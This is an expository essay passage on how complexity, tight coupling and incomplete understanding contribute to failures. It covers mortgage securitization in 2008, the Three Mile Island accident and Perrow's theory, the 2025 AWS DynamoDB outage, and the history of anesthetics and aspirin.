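In *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012), Foote, Gerardi and Willen, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Boston and Atlanta, argue that investors in mortgage securities lost money mainly because they believed house prices would keep rising, not because they could not understand the securities. They say that issuers gave investors plenty of information about the loans and that investors used it to measure the risks accurately. If they are right, clearer securities may not have prevented much of the damage.

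The belief that house prices would keep rising could make even a bad loan look safe. If a borrower cannot pay but the house has risen in value, the borrower can sell it or refinance, and the lender gets its money back. This worked for several years. Among borrowers with credit scores below 620 who took out securitized loans between 2000 and 2005, more than 80 percent either repaid or avoided serious delinquency for the first two years. Then, as house prices fell, failure rates rose at about the same time for several kinds of risky loans.

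Foote and colleagues also point out that the banks that created and sold the securities kept many of them, and that their losses nearly brought down the financial system in late 2008. Banks that had set out to trick their customers would presumably have tried harder to get rid of the securities. The timing also makes it harder to blame new and confusing products, because banks had issued complex mortgage securities since the 1980s and CDOs since the early 1990s.

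Even an investor who read all 3,787,800 pages would not have learned what houses would cost in 2008, but complexity may still have made the losses worse. Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2016) tested this in *Complexity in Structured Finance*, using mortgage securities, mostly subprime, issued between 1999 and 2007. They measured each deal's complexity by its number of loan groups and tranches, the length of its prospectus, and how many of those pages described the loans and the division of payments. The average deal had 16 tranches and a 147-page prospectus. One deal had 68 tranches and a prospectus of almost 400 pages.

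By August 2013, 37 percent of the securities originally rated AAA had defaulted. Ghent and colleagues found that the chance of default was 6.2 percentage points higher for a AAA security from a deal that was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between deals) more complex. That difference is about 17 percent of the average rate. The published version, Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2019), gives 18 percent.

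Worse loans do not seem to explain the result. Banks may have used more elaborate structures for the harmless purpose of making safe securities from such loans, but if those structures had worked, securities with the same rating should have been about equally safe. Adjusting for the loans' performance also made little difference. Ghent and colleagues suggest that complicated rules may have let money flow to junior tranches while the loans were doing well, leaving less for the senior tranches later. This would have benefited issuers, who usually owned the most junior piece.

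Investors did not receive higher interest on the more complex securities, so they seem not to have recognized the extra risk. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that they measured risk accurately. The claim may still be true of the average security. Investors may have priced the broad differences between loans correctly but missed the effects of particular structures.

The comparison cannot prove that complexity caused the extra defaults, since banks may have used complex deals for loans that were worse in ways the data did not show. When the economists accounted for borrowers' credit scores and other details, which they had for only about half the securities, the effect of complexity across all ratings fell by about a third. They also defined default broadly, to include any loss of principal, however small, and any large enough fall in a security's rating.

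Even if complexity caused the whole difference, making every deal simpler by one standard deviation would have reduced the default rate of AAA securities, supposedly the safest, only from 37 percent to about 31 percent. That would have saved investors money, but the fall in house prices explains the scale of the failures better than the length of the prospectuses does.

Ghent and colleagues left out CDOs, partly because data were hard to get. Foote and colleagues acknowledge that the top tranches of CDOs did much worse than the top tranches of mortgage-backed securities, although the same investment banks made both and subprime loans ultimately backed both. Too much optimism about house prices does not by itself explain this difference. The second layer of tranches in CDOs may help explain it. In a simulation by Coval and colleagues, such a layer could turn a moderate error about defaults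 into a very large loss. On this evidence, complexity probably did not create the false belief about house prices, but it increased the losses that belief caused.

### A run on securities

Losses on subprime mortgages also had to spread to cause a worldwide crisis. The economist Gary Gorton compares what happened to a bank run in which other financial firms withdrew their money. Banks borrowed cash short-term, with securities as collateral. Lenders did not need to examine the assets behind a AAA-rated security as long as everyone trusted the rating. When subprime losses appeared, lenders could not easily tell which securities contained them or which banks would suffer, so they demanded more collateral or stopped lending.

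Suppose a bank has been borrowing $98 against every $100 of securities. If lenders will now lend only $80, the bank must immediately find another $18. It may have to sell securities, which pushes down their price and reduces the value of other banks' collateral. Those banks then have to sell too. This is tight coupling, in which one failure leads to the next with little time to intervene.

Runs happened long before CDOs, so they do not require complexity. But complexity can make a run worse by making it take longer to find out which institutions are sound. Ghent and colleagues point to theories in which trading collapses because some investors know more than others, and they think this may have happened with mortgage securities.

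When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, people feared much larger losses than the failure directly caused. According to Haldane, people believed Lehman was a party to about $5 trillion of credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a borrower's default. After gains and losses on these contracts largely canceled out, the net payments were only about $5 billion. But nobody could see the whole network of contracts in advance. A bank might know that it had bought insurance from a second bank without knowing whether that bank depended on a third.

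Haldane used a simulation to show when this ignorance mattered. In it, banks that insured one another each had a 10 percent chance of default, and Haldane calculated the range of reasonable prices for a credit default swap. When there was little uncertainty about the links between banks, as in good times, increasing the number of counterparties from two to 50 narrowed the range from 18 to 2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) because it spread the risk. When uncertainty was high, as in a panic, the same increase widened the range from 27 to 87 basis points.

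### Simplifying finance after the crisis

Haldane recommended putting a central counterparty between buyers and sellers, so that each firm would need to worry about only one institution instead of a chain of firms it didn't know. He also wanted firms to cancel contracts that offset one another, a practice that had already reduced outstanding credit default swaps by as much as 30 percent. American and European laws later required central clearing for many standard derivatives. Central clearing removes much of the uncertainty about who owes what to whom, but it makes the safety of the central counterparty extremely important.

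The American Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 instead required mortgage originators to keep some of the risk of the loans they sold, so that they would care whether borrowers repaid. Loans of high enough quality were exempt. Foote and colleagues doubted that this would prevent another crisis, since a lender who expects house prices to rise will gladly keep some of the risk. They thought governments should concentrate on making housing finance able to survive a large fall in prices, because economists cannot reliably predict bubbles.

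The European Union created a label for "simple, transparent and standardised" securitizations and generally banned new securitizations made from pieces of others, which rules out most CDO-squareds. Billio, Dufour and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity and the default risk of mortgage-backed securities*, found that mortgage deals meeting the label's criteria had annual delinquency rates 0.77 percent lower and coped better with economic shocks. Some of this difference may have come from banks choosing better loans for these deals rather than from investors understanding them better.

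In June 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening some of the safeguards by reducing the checks that investors must make and the information that issuers must report, while keeping the label. It argued that the cost of complying was discouraging banks and investors from using securitization. The proposal needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member governments.

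## Accidents from interactions nobody foresaw

The idea of tight coupling, which helps explain the run on mortgage securities in 2008, came from a study of a nuclear accident. On March 28, 1979, several small faults occurred within seconds of one another at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood the situation for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The American sociologist Charles Perrow concluded that some technologies will have such accidents however hard people try to prevent them.

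The reactor heated water under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. Pumps circulated this water through two steam generators, where its heat turned a separate supply of water, the feedwater, into steam for the turbine. The feedwater thus also cooled the reactor. A tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, controlled the pressure in the reactor. If the pressure rose too high, a relief valve on top of the tank opened. If that valve stuck open, the operators could close a backup, the block valve.

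### The first eight minutes at Three Mile Island

At 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m., with the reactor at 97 percent power, the feedwater pumps stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air lines that controlled valves in the purifying equipment. This had happened at least twice before. The turbine shut down automatically. Pressure in the reactor rose, and the relief valve opened as it should. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the nuclear chain reaction. Radioactive decay in the fuel still produced about 6 percent as much heat as the reactor had before the shutdown. The operators could follow all of this on their instruments, and they had trained for it.

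Three emergency pumps started, to replace the lost feedwater. An operator saw that they were running, but a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines kept the water from reaching the steam generators. Two lights on the panel showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. Craig Faust, one of the operators, found the closed valves eight minutes into the accident and opened them. A presidential commission later concluded that the delay had not significantly affected the outcome, although it had distracted the crew.

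The relief valve did much more harm. It should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water escaped through it. Its indicator light showed only whether the valve's electric power was on, not whether the valve was open. The power had gone off, so the operators assumed the valve had closed. They could have discovered the mistake only by working it out from other instruments.

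After about two minutes, the pressure had fallen so far that two large emergency pumps automatically began pouring about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. Meanwhile, the water level in the pressurizer was rising. The control room had no gauge for the water covering the core, so the operators judged it from the pressurizer level, which was normally a good guide. They had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without steam at the top they would have trouble controlling the pressure and might damage the system. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, the operator Edward Frederick shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

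He thought the reactor was getting too much water, but it was losing water. Soon the remaining water began to boil, and steam bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer, which raised the level there even more.

The commission thought the operators should have recognized a leak, because the readings available to them showed that the pressure was falling while the temperature of the cooling water had stopped changing. But George Kunder, a technical superintendent who arrived at 4:45, had never seen a high level in the pressurizer together with low pressure, and the crew had not encountered this combination on the job or in simulator training. More than 100 alarms had gone off within minutes. Faust told the commission that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it "wasn't giving us any useful information".

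### Two more hours of evidence

The leak produced other signs, and the operators had an explanation for some of them.

| Time | What the operators could observe | How they responded |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | The drainpipe below the relief valve was hotter than 200°F, which one written procedure gave as a sign that the valve was open | They knew that a valve there had been leaking slightly for some time, and thought the pipe was still hot from the valve's brief opening |
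| 4:11 | Water was collecting at the bottom of the building around the reactor | They did not know where it came from, and later stopped pumping it out in case it was radioactive |
| 4:20 | Instruments detected more neutrons than normal in the core | They did not recognize this as a sign of steam |
| Soon after 5:00 | The pumps that circulated the cooling water were shaking violently, because they were pumping steam as well as water | They shut the pumps down to protect them, the last two at 5:41 |

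Someone closed the block valve at 6:22, after the relief valve had been open for two hours and 22 minutes. The manufacturer's representative had asked about the block valve during a conference call, but Frederick testified at one point that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested closing it, and at another that the crew could think of nothing else to do.

Closing the block valve stopped the leak, but almost another hour passed before the operators turned the emergency pumps back up. At 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been above the water. Parts of it reached perhaps 4,000°F. Hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded that afternoon, but the building around the reactor held. If the crew had left the emergency pumps running, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience.

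An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which made the Three Mile Island reactor, had foreseen much of this. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same company. The operators there had also cut the emergency water, but the reactor was at low power and they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The engineer then warned colleagues in writing that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. The company had not sent new instructions to Three Mile Island by the time of the accident.

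### Why Perrow called the accident normal

Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, counts four failures at Three Mile Island. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, probably the light for the relief valve. (Strictly speaking, the light worked, since it correctly showed that the power was off.)

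Perrow argued that two properties make a technology vulnerable to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one stage can show up in another that seems unrelated. Operators of complex systems also have to rely on indirect information, such as inferring the water level in one tank from the level in another. The second is tight coupling, which leaves people little time or slack to intervene.

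He treated the two properties as independent and placed technologies and organizations on a chart.

| | Linear: failures are easy to follow | Complex: failures can interact unexpectedly |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| **Loosely coupled** | Assembly line | University |

A nuclear plant can fail in ways that are hard to understand, and it leaves operators little time to understand them. Dams, assembly lines and universities do not have both problems. If a dam breaks, engineers can understand what is happening, though they cannot keep the water from reaching whatever is below. When a machine in the middle of an assembly line fails, it does not interact in unexpected ways with a machine near the end. A university is full of unplanned interactions, but someone can usually replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

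Perrow called an accident "normal" if it came from these properties of the system, not because he thought it would happen often. Even if each of 400 plants had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an accident every year, there would be one somewhere about every 25 years. Perrow thought most accidents were of another kind, in which a component fails and causes damage in a way that people could have anticipated and prevented. He put the Challenger disaster, the Chernobyl explosion of 1986 and the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, in that group.

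He concluded from Bhopal that catastrophes are rarer still. The leak killed thousands partly because many people lived nearby and had no warning. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but each time some other condition for a catastrophe was missing.

Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safeguards meant to prevent accidents also add complexity and may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the explosion. Backups can also make people overconfident. The space shuttle's joints had a second O-ring in case the first failed. This backup reassured the people who decided to launch Challenger in cold weather, but both rings failed together.

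Perrow saw a similar difficulty in deciding who should be in charge. A tightly coupled system needs a fast, centrally directed response, but only the people working closest to an unexpected interaction may understand it, and they need freedom to act. He doubted that an organization could provide both. He therefore recommended abandoning or sharply reducing some technologies that could kill hundreds of people at once, and redesigning others to be simpler and more loosely coupled. Canada's CANDU reactors, for example, were reportedly more forgiving than American ones, though much less efficient.

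### Organizations that seldom fail

Crews on an aircraft carrier's deck launch and land jets in quick succession beside fuel and weapons. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied these crews in response to the claim that such organizations must eventually fail spectacularly. They found that understanding of the work was spread among many people, because nobody, on or off the ship, could know every task needed to fly the aircraft safely and on time.

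Aircraft carriers became a standard example in research on high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, a summary of a 1991 paper by Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, also lists the US air traffic control system and a Californian power grid that included the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

The researchers attributed these good records to habits such as noticing small failures, learning from them, and letting people with the relevant knowledge make decisions in a crisis. At least three people check the setting of the gear that catches landing planes, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, nobody had fixed the purifying equipment after it leaked twice, and the crew had gotten used to a hot drainpipe.

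But the researchers had chosen organizations with good records, so they could not tell whether less safe organizations had the same habits. Karlene Roberts, one of the carrier researchers, also acknowledged in the first chapter of *Organizing for Reliability* that the units they studied did not necessarily represent their whole organizations.

### Controlling the system as a whole

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) objected in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that these organizations were not good counterexamples to Perrow, because engineers had deliberately made them loosely coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors that affect one another mainly when a plane crosses a boundary, much like the rooms in Herbert Simon's nearly decomposable building. They also keep planes far enough apart to leave time for correcting mistakes. Perrow said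 that separation rules had made air traffic control more loosely coupled, so the two sides disagreed less about it than their theories suggest.

An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay flights or send planes elsewhere. A sailor can call off a landing without knowing the wider situation, because the nearby airspace is usually empty. At a busy airport, a pilot who calls off a landing may fly into the path of a plane taking off from another runway.

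Leveson and colleagues also criticized Perrow. They agreed that complexity and coupling matter, but thought he defined them too vaguely and was wrong to give each industry a single place on his chart. Nuclear plants can have very different designs, and he classed spacecraft as tightly coupled although their designers try hard to keep them loosely coupled. The chart also predicted accidents poorly. Nobody had accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon in more than 60 years, and airliners seldom crashed, though he put both in his most dangerous category. Mining and manufacturing, which he rated as safer, included some very dangerous workplaces. Perrow had admitted that he might have placed some systems by "a rough idea of the frequency of system accidents", which would make his argument circular.

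They also thought that Perrow and the high-reliability researchers paid too much attention to parts that fail. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999 although every part probably worked as specified. Its legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded during the descent, which was normal. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. A second set of legs or a second computer running the same software would not have prevented the loss.

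Leveson and colleagues therefore treat safety as a problem of control. Engineers decide which conditions must always hold, such as water covering a reactor's core, and then design equipment, procedures and management to enforce them. Whoever controls the system, whether a person or a program, also needs an accurate picture of its state. At Three Mile Island, the operators wrongly believed that the relief valve was closed and that the reactor was full of water. A sensor on the valve itself and a gauge for the water over the core would have corrected both beliefs. Engineers can often improve control without adding a backup, for instance by removing a hazardous material or giving two pipes different connectors so that nobody can swap them.

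This approach offers more practical advice than Perrow's, but it is hard to test against past accidents, because after almost any accident an investigator can name a condition that somebody failed to enforce.

### What evidence could settle the dispute

Neither a plane crash nor a fall in the number of crashes settles whether Perrow was right. A record without accidents is also weak evidence when accidents are rare. If the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation had been 5 percent a year, the chance of getting through 60 years without one would still have been about 5 percent (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The record makes a risk much above 5 percent unlikely, but it is consistent with a risk of 1 or 2 percent a year, which would be alarming. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined near misses with American nuclear weapons and thought they supported Perrow. Leveson and colleagues replied that the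 same near misses could also be evidence of how well the safeguards worked.

A better test would compare facilities that do the same dangerous job with different designs, such as many chemical plants that handle the same gas. Engineers who did not know the plants' safety records would rate how complex and tightly coupled each design was. Researchers would then count accidents and near misses per year of operation, separating out those caused by unexpected interactions. Perrow's theory predicts more of these events in the complex, tightly coupled plants, even among the best run. If good habits are enough to prevent them, well-run plants should have few, whatever their design.

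To test the control approach, analysts would have to list each plant's weaknesses before any accidents, so that others could later check how many accidents the list had covered. Researchers would also need to study plants that had no accidents. Perrow noted that investigators tend to blame whatever conditions they find after an accident, without checking whether other plants run safely under the same conditions.

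### How Amazon's database lost its address

On the night of October 19, 2025, programs across the internet could not find DynamoDB, a database that Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents to other companies and also uses to run many of its own services. The failure was in AWS's most popular region, US-EAST-1, a group of data centers in Northern Virginia. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the outage disabled the messaging service Signal for hours, along with some of Amazon's own entertainment services.

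A program reaches DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which supplies the numerical addresses of machines that can take the request. AWS uses software to manage these addresses because the region has hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB, and the addresses must change constantly as machines fail or AWS adds new ones. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing which machines each DynamoDB name should lead to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They work independently in separate groups of data centers so that if one fails, the others can carry on.

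Before the outage, one Enactor had become unusually slow. The plan numbers here are invented.

1. The slow Enactor takes plan 100, checks that it is newer than the plan in use, and starts updating DynamoDB's names one by one.
2. The Planner keeps writing newer plans. A fast Enactor takes plan 140 and updates every name with it.
3. The fast Enactor begins its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than 140.
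4. Meanwhile, the slow Enactor reaches DynamoDB's main name for the region and replaces plan 140 with plan 100. It checked the plan's age only at the start, and that result is now out of date.
5. The clean-up deletes plan 100. Because the main name now depends on that plan, all its addresses disappear.

The record was now empty. Deleting a plan that was in use had left the system in a state where no Enactor could install another plan, so people had to repair it by hand.

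Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes acts first. The outage fits Perrow's warning about safeguards, since AWS ran three Enactors for safety, and a single one could not have overwritten another's work. But it also fits Leveson's account, because AWS could have kept all three and still prevented the outage by programming them not to delete a plan in use.

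### Why recovery took until the afternoon

The database's main domain name lost its addresses at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25 a.m. But AWS dates the end of the disruption to 2:20 p.m., almost twelve hours later, because the database outage had caused other problems that continued after the database came back.

AWS also rents out virtual computers, which run on its physical servers. A management program keeps a temporary claim, or lease, on each server and has to use the DynamoDB database to renew it every few minutes. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases expired. Virtual computers that were already running continued normally, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

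When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew leases on a huge number of servers at once. If requests expire after five minutes but have to wait ten minutes in line, they all expire before their turn and have to rejoin the line, so the program is always busy and never catches up. AWS's program got stuck in much this way, and the engineers had no established procedure for it. They tried several remedies, and at 4:14 they began limiting new requests and restarting parts of the program to clear the lines. By 5:28 every server had a lease.

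New virtual computers could now start, but many could not communicate because another program had a backlog of network settings to send them. Load balancers, which spread incoming requests among computers and test whether each one is healthy, were testing new computers before their settings arrived. The load balancers removed computers that failed and put them back when they passed a later test. This extra work slowed the tests, which triggered an automatic safeguard that took even more computers out of service. At 9:36 engineers switched the safeguard off, and the healthy computers returned to service.

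Switching off an automatic safeguard therefore helped AWS, whereas cutting back the emergency pumps ruined the reactor at Three Mile Island. Leveson and colleagues point out that departing from prescribed procedures has prevented some accidents and caused others, and that the information needed to tell the two cases apart usually comes too late. The AWS engineers had an advantage because they had already found the original fault and knew why the tests were unreliable.

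Some customers could not report the problem. AWS's support website switched to another region as planned, but a program that checks customers' accounts then returned wrong results and locked legitimate users out. The website could bypass this check only when the program did not respond.

### Reconstructing the two accidents

Investigators could explain both accidents once they had time and the records. Eight days after Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, published *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979). It listed six possible failures of people, design and equipment and gave a preliminary chronology of the first 16 hours. The presidential commission questioned the people involved and reported in October 1979, but it could not establish why the emergency feedwater valves had been closed or who deserved credit for closing the block valve. Nobody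 could look inside the reactor until 1982, and engineers took several more years to learn how much of the core had melted.

AWS published a detailed explanation within little more than a week. Its engineers could examine the programs without waiting for anything to cool. But AWS was investigating itself, and outsiders cannot check its account the way the commission could check testimony against plant records. AWS does not explain why one Enactor was so slow. Perrow warned that investigators with a stake in the result tend to blame operators and spare the design, but AWS blamed a hidden defect in its own software. It has also committed to publishing such reports after major failures, though it decides what goes into them.

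The damaged reactor at Three Mile Island never ran again, and the changes after the accident went far beyond the stuck valve. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC, as then organized, could not pursue safety effectively, and recommended restructuring it. The NRC began requiring a direct indication of whether a relief valve is open and instruments that warn when a core is losing its cooling. Power companies improved operator training and set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

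AWS customers debated whether to keep copies of their systems in several regions or stop using such services, according to InfoQ (2025). Customers who already kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, though the copies fell out of sync with the tables in Virginia. A second region does not help if it has a hidden dependence on the first, like the dependence of Toyota's several suppliers on one chip plant. For part of the night, some users of an AWS data-analysis service could not log in anywhere in the world, because every region looked up their accounts in Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier DynamoDB failure in the same part of the country, in September 2015, that also spread to other services.

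AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the race condition before turning them back on. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when tests fail, and to slow incoming work when queues grow long. Its engineers began building a test of how the lease program recovers, so that they could practice handling a failure they had to work out during the outage.

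## Drugs and tools used without knowing why they work

Doctors have used drugs to make patients unconscious since the 1840s without knowing how the drugs do it. AWS could explain its outage within days because its own engineers had written the programs that failed, but nobody designed the human brain. More than 300 million people a year receive general anesthesia, according to *Windows to Consciousness*, a review of research on the subject.

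### The dentist's secret liquid

On October 16, 1846, at the Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, the dentist William Morton had a patient named Gilbert Abbot breathe ether vapor from a glass globe. The surgeon John Warren then cut into a growth on Abbot's jaw. In an account quoted in *Ether Anesthesia, Its History and Semi-Centennial Anniversary*, Warren wrote that Abbot seemed asleep after four or five minutes and did not react to an incision two or three inches long. Later in the operation, Abbot began to move his limbs and cry out.

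Crawford Long had tried this before Morton. *A history of the shared airway* notes that Long removed a neck tumor under ether in 1842 but did not publish an account until 1849.

George Hayward, another surgeon at the Boston hospital, called the October 16 operation a partial success. The next day he removed a large fatty tumor from the arm of a woman who was completely unconscious. In a recollection reprinted in *Surgery*, he wrote that he had thought only Morton knew what the liquid was. It was ether, which Morton called his "composition".

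The surgeons could not explain how the drug worked and at first did not even know its name. But they could see at once whether a patient lay still, and the alternative was to operate on someone who was awake.

### Learning the dose

Doctors began using chloroform in 1847, and within months it had killed Hannah Greener, a fifteen-year-old English girl. She lost consciousness in half a minute and died about two minutes after a surgeon began removing her toenail, according to *Anesthesia*, a list of early deaths published in 1852.

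The English doctor John Snow, better known for tracing cholera to a London water pump, thought that deaths under chloroform were caused by the way it was given. His *On the Administration of Chloroform* (1851) lists the deaths one by one. In eight of the first eleven, the patient inhaled chloroform from a soaked handkerchief or napkin. In two, the patient used an inhaler, and no medical person gave the drug. Snow did not state the method in the remaining case.

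The list is weak evidence by itself. If doctors used handkerchiefs for nine patients in ten, most deaths would follow handkerchiefs even if inhalers were no safer. Snow also needed to know how many patients had survived each method. But he had other reasons to want to control the dose. *Anæsthesia* (1926), an address to a medical society in Bristol, describes Snow's experiments to find what percentages of chloroform vapor stopped the heart and the breathing. A doctor holding a handkerchief over someone's face can't tell what percentage the patient is inhaling.

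More than a century later, anesthesiologists adopted a standard measure of dose that also required no theory. In 1965 Ted Eger and colleagues defined the minimum alveolar concentration, or MAC, as the concentration of a gas in the lungs that keeps half of patients from moving in response to a standard painful stimulus. John Severinghaus recalled that the idea came from a lunchtime discussion and that he chose the abbreviation because it resembled Mach, the ratio of a plane's speed to the speed of sound (*In conversation with…John Wendell Severinghaus*).

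The MAC keeps only half of patients from moving, which is too few for surgery, so doctors give more. *Evolution of Electroencephalogram Signal Analysis Techniques during Anesthesia* puts the amount that prevents movement at 1.3 times the MAC. For a gas with a MAC of 2 percent, that is 2.6 percent. Doctors have also learned from experience how to adjust the dose. Older, pregnant or very cold patients need less, while patients with a fever or a history of alcoholism need more.

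Movement is convenient to measure, but it is not the same as consciousness. Patients usually stop responding to spoken commands at a lower concentration of anesthetic than the one that keeps them still during surgery. If a doctor has also given a drug that paralyzes the muscles, a patient who wakes up can't show it by moving.

### From fats to proteins

Around 1900, Hans Horst Meyer and Charles Ernest Overton separately found that the more easily an anesthetic dissolves in fat, the less of it a patient needs. The relationship held across drugs whose potency differed by several orders of magnitude. Nerve cells have fatty membranes, so Meyer and Overton supposed that anesthetics dissolve in the membrane and disrupt the cell. This also seemed to explain why chemicals as different as ether and xenon have the same effect.

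Researchers later found exceptions. *The Molecular Mechanisms of Anesthetic Action* describes compounds that dissolve well in fat and so should be good anesthetics, but have little or no effect. Some anesthetics also come in two mirror-image forms that dissolve equally well but differ in strength. This difference is hard to explain with a membrane theory, but it could arise if anesthetics bind to proteins, because one form may fit a pocket in a protein better than the other, as a right glove fits the right hand better than the left.

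In 1984 Nicholas Franks and Bill Lieb tested anesthetics on luciferase, the protein that makes fireflies glow, in a preparation that contained no fat. Halothane, a common anesthetic gas, reduced the protein's activity by up to 50 percent at the concentrations doctors use, according to *Developments in the Study of Inert Gas Biological Effects*. Across different anesthetics, the effect on luciferase followed the pattern Meyer and Overton had found. This showed that the old correlation could arise from proteins with greasy pockets, so it was not specific evidence that anesthetics act on membranes. The experiment did not identify the protein responsible for anesthesia, because people have no luciferase in their brains.

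Researchers then looked for proteins in the brain that anesthetics affect. The best-known candidate is the GABA-A receptor, which responds to GABA, a chemical that quiets nerve cells. Many articles call propofol, a widely used injected anesthetic, a "GABAergic" drug, as though this receptor were its main target.

Kale, Goldstein and Pandit (2026) examined that description in *Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?* by combining results from 310 laboratory studies. They compared the concentrations at which propofol produced half its maximum effect on different proteins. A lower concentration means the protein is more sensitive to the drug.

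| Protein | Concentration of propofol (micromolar) |
|---|---|
| A nicotinic receptor found in the brain | 3.13 |
| HCN1 channel | 4.19 |
| GABA-A receptor | 5.44 |

Given these numbers, nobody can single out the GABA-A receptor on the grounds that propofol affects it most strongly. But the differences are small and the numbers come from experiments in different laboratories, so they don't show that the nicotinic receptor is the real target either. Most of the other anesthetics also acted on several proteins at similar concentrations.

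Experiments on animals also suggest that several proteins contribute. Mice without HCN1 still became unconscious on propofol, but they needed a 47 percent higher dose. Ketamine is usually thought to work by blocking the NMDA receptor, but a drug that blocks only that receptor does not anesthetize rodents. Kale and colleagues conclude that anesthetics probably work by slightly disturbing many proteins at once.

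Some researchers still favor a single target. *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* cites the correlation with fat solubility as evidence that anesthetics act mainly on microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. This is a minority view, but the disagreement shows that the correlation does little to settle where anesthetics act.

### Why a target would not be enough

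Even if researchers agreed on every protein that propofol has to affect, they still wouldn't know how those effects combine to cause unconsciousness. An 8 percent reduction in one protein's activity may matter more than a 20 percent reduction in another's, because it may affect more important cells. Kale and colleagues say that nobody knows how to convert such percentages into an effect on a patient.

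Researchers have therefore turned to circuits of nerve cells. *Loss-of-consciousness* reports that GABAergic drugs can produce anesthesia deep enough for painless surgery when researchers inject them into one small area of the brainstem. This suggests that an anesthetic might act through the brain's own mechanism for fainting or sleep, without having to disturb the whole brain directly. But the injections show only that acting on that area is enough to cause anesthesia. A drug in the bloodstream reaches the whole brain and may work in other ways too.

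*Bridging neural circuits and clinical outcomes* describes how, under many anesthetics, brain cells remain active but distant regions communicate less effectively. Two leading theories of consciousness predict that this would cause unconsciousness. One holds that people are conscious of information when it becomes available across the brain, and the other that consciousness depends on how far the brain works as an integrated whole. Observing the weaker communication therefore does little to show which theory is right. Ketamine complicates matters further, because a patient's senses may stay active while the brain no longer combines the information they provide.

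A full explanation of anesthesia must connect the proteins to the circuits, and the circuits to the patient's experience. The last step is the hardest, because a doctor can observe whether a patient responds but not whether the patient is experiencing anything. *General Anesthetic Actions on GABAA Receptors* points out that after more than 160 years of using anesthetics, there was still no agreement on what defines the anesthetized state.

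### What explaining aspirin made possible

The German company Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and people took it for pain and fever for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. In 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops tissues from making prostaglandins, chemicals that contribute to pain, fever and swelling. Because prostaglandins also protect the lining of the stomach, his finding explained aspirin's most familiar side effect, stomach irritation.

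Aspirin works by disabling an enzyme called cyclooxygenase. In 1995 researchers published a detailed picture of the enzyme after aspirin had chemically modified it, which showed how the drug blocks the channel where the enzyme's reaction takes place. *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022) dates the explanation to 1995. Researchers could already explain in 1971 why aspirin both relieves pain and upsets the stomach, but a chemist designing a molecule to fit the enzyme needed the later work.

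The explanation also showed why a small daily dose can help prevent heart attacks. Aspirin disables the enzyme permanently, and platelets, the blood cells that form clots, can't make more of it. Each platelet lives about ten days and stays affected until it dies.

Around 1990, researchers found a second form of the enzyme, which is more involved in inflammation and less involved in protecting the stomach. Drug companies could then look for a molecule that blocked only the second form. Merck's drug, Vioxx, did cause fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers. But in 2004 the company withdrew it after a trial found that people taking it had nearly twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as people taking a placebo. Some researchers had used the theory of how aspirin works to predict such a danger, because the second form also helps make a prostaglandin that discourages clotting,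 but it took a trial to show how large the risk was.

### Faster wheels without better physics

People were improving bows and kayaks long before anyone had a science of mechanics. They may have done this by copying whatever worked best in each generation and occasionally changing it for the better. In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment testing whether people must understand a tool to improve it this way.

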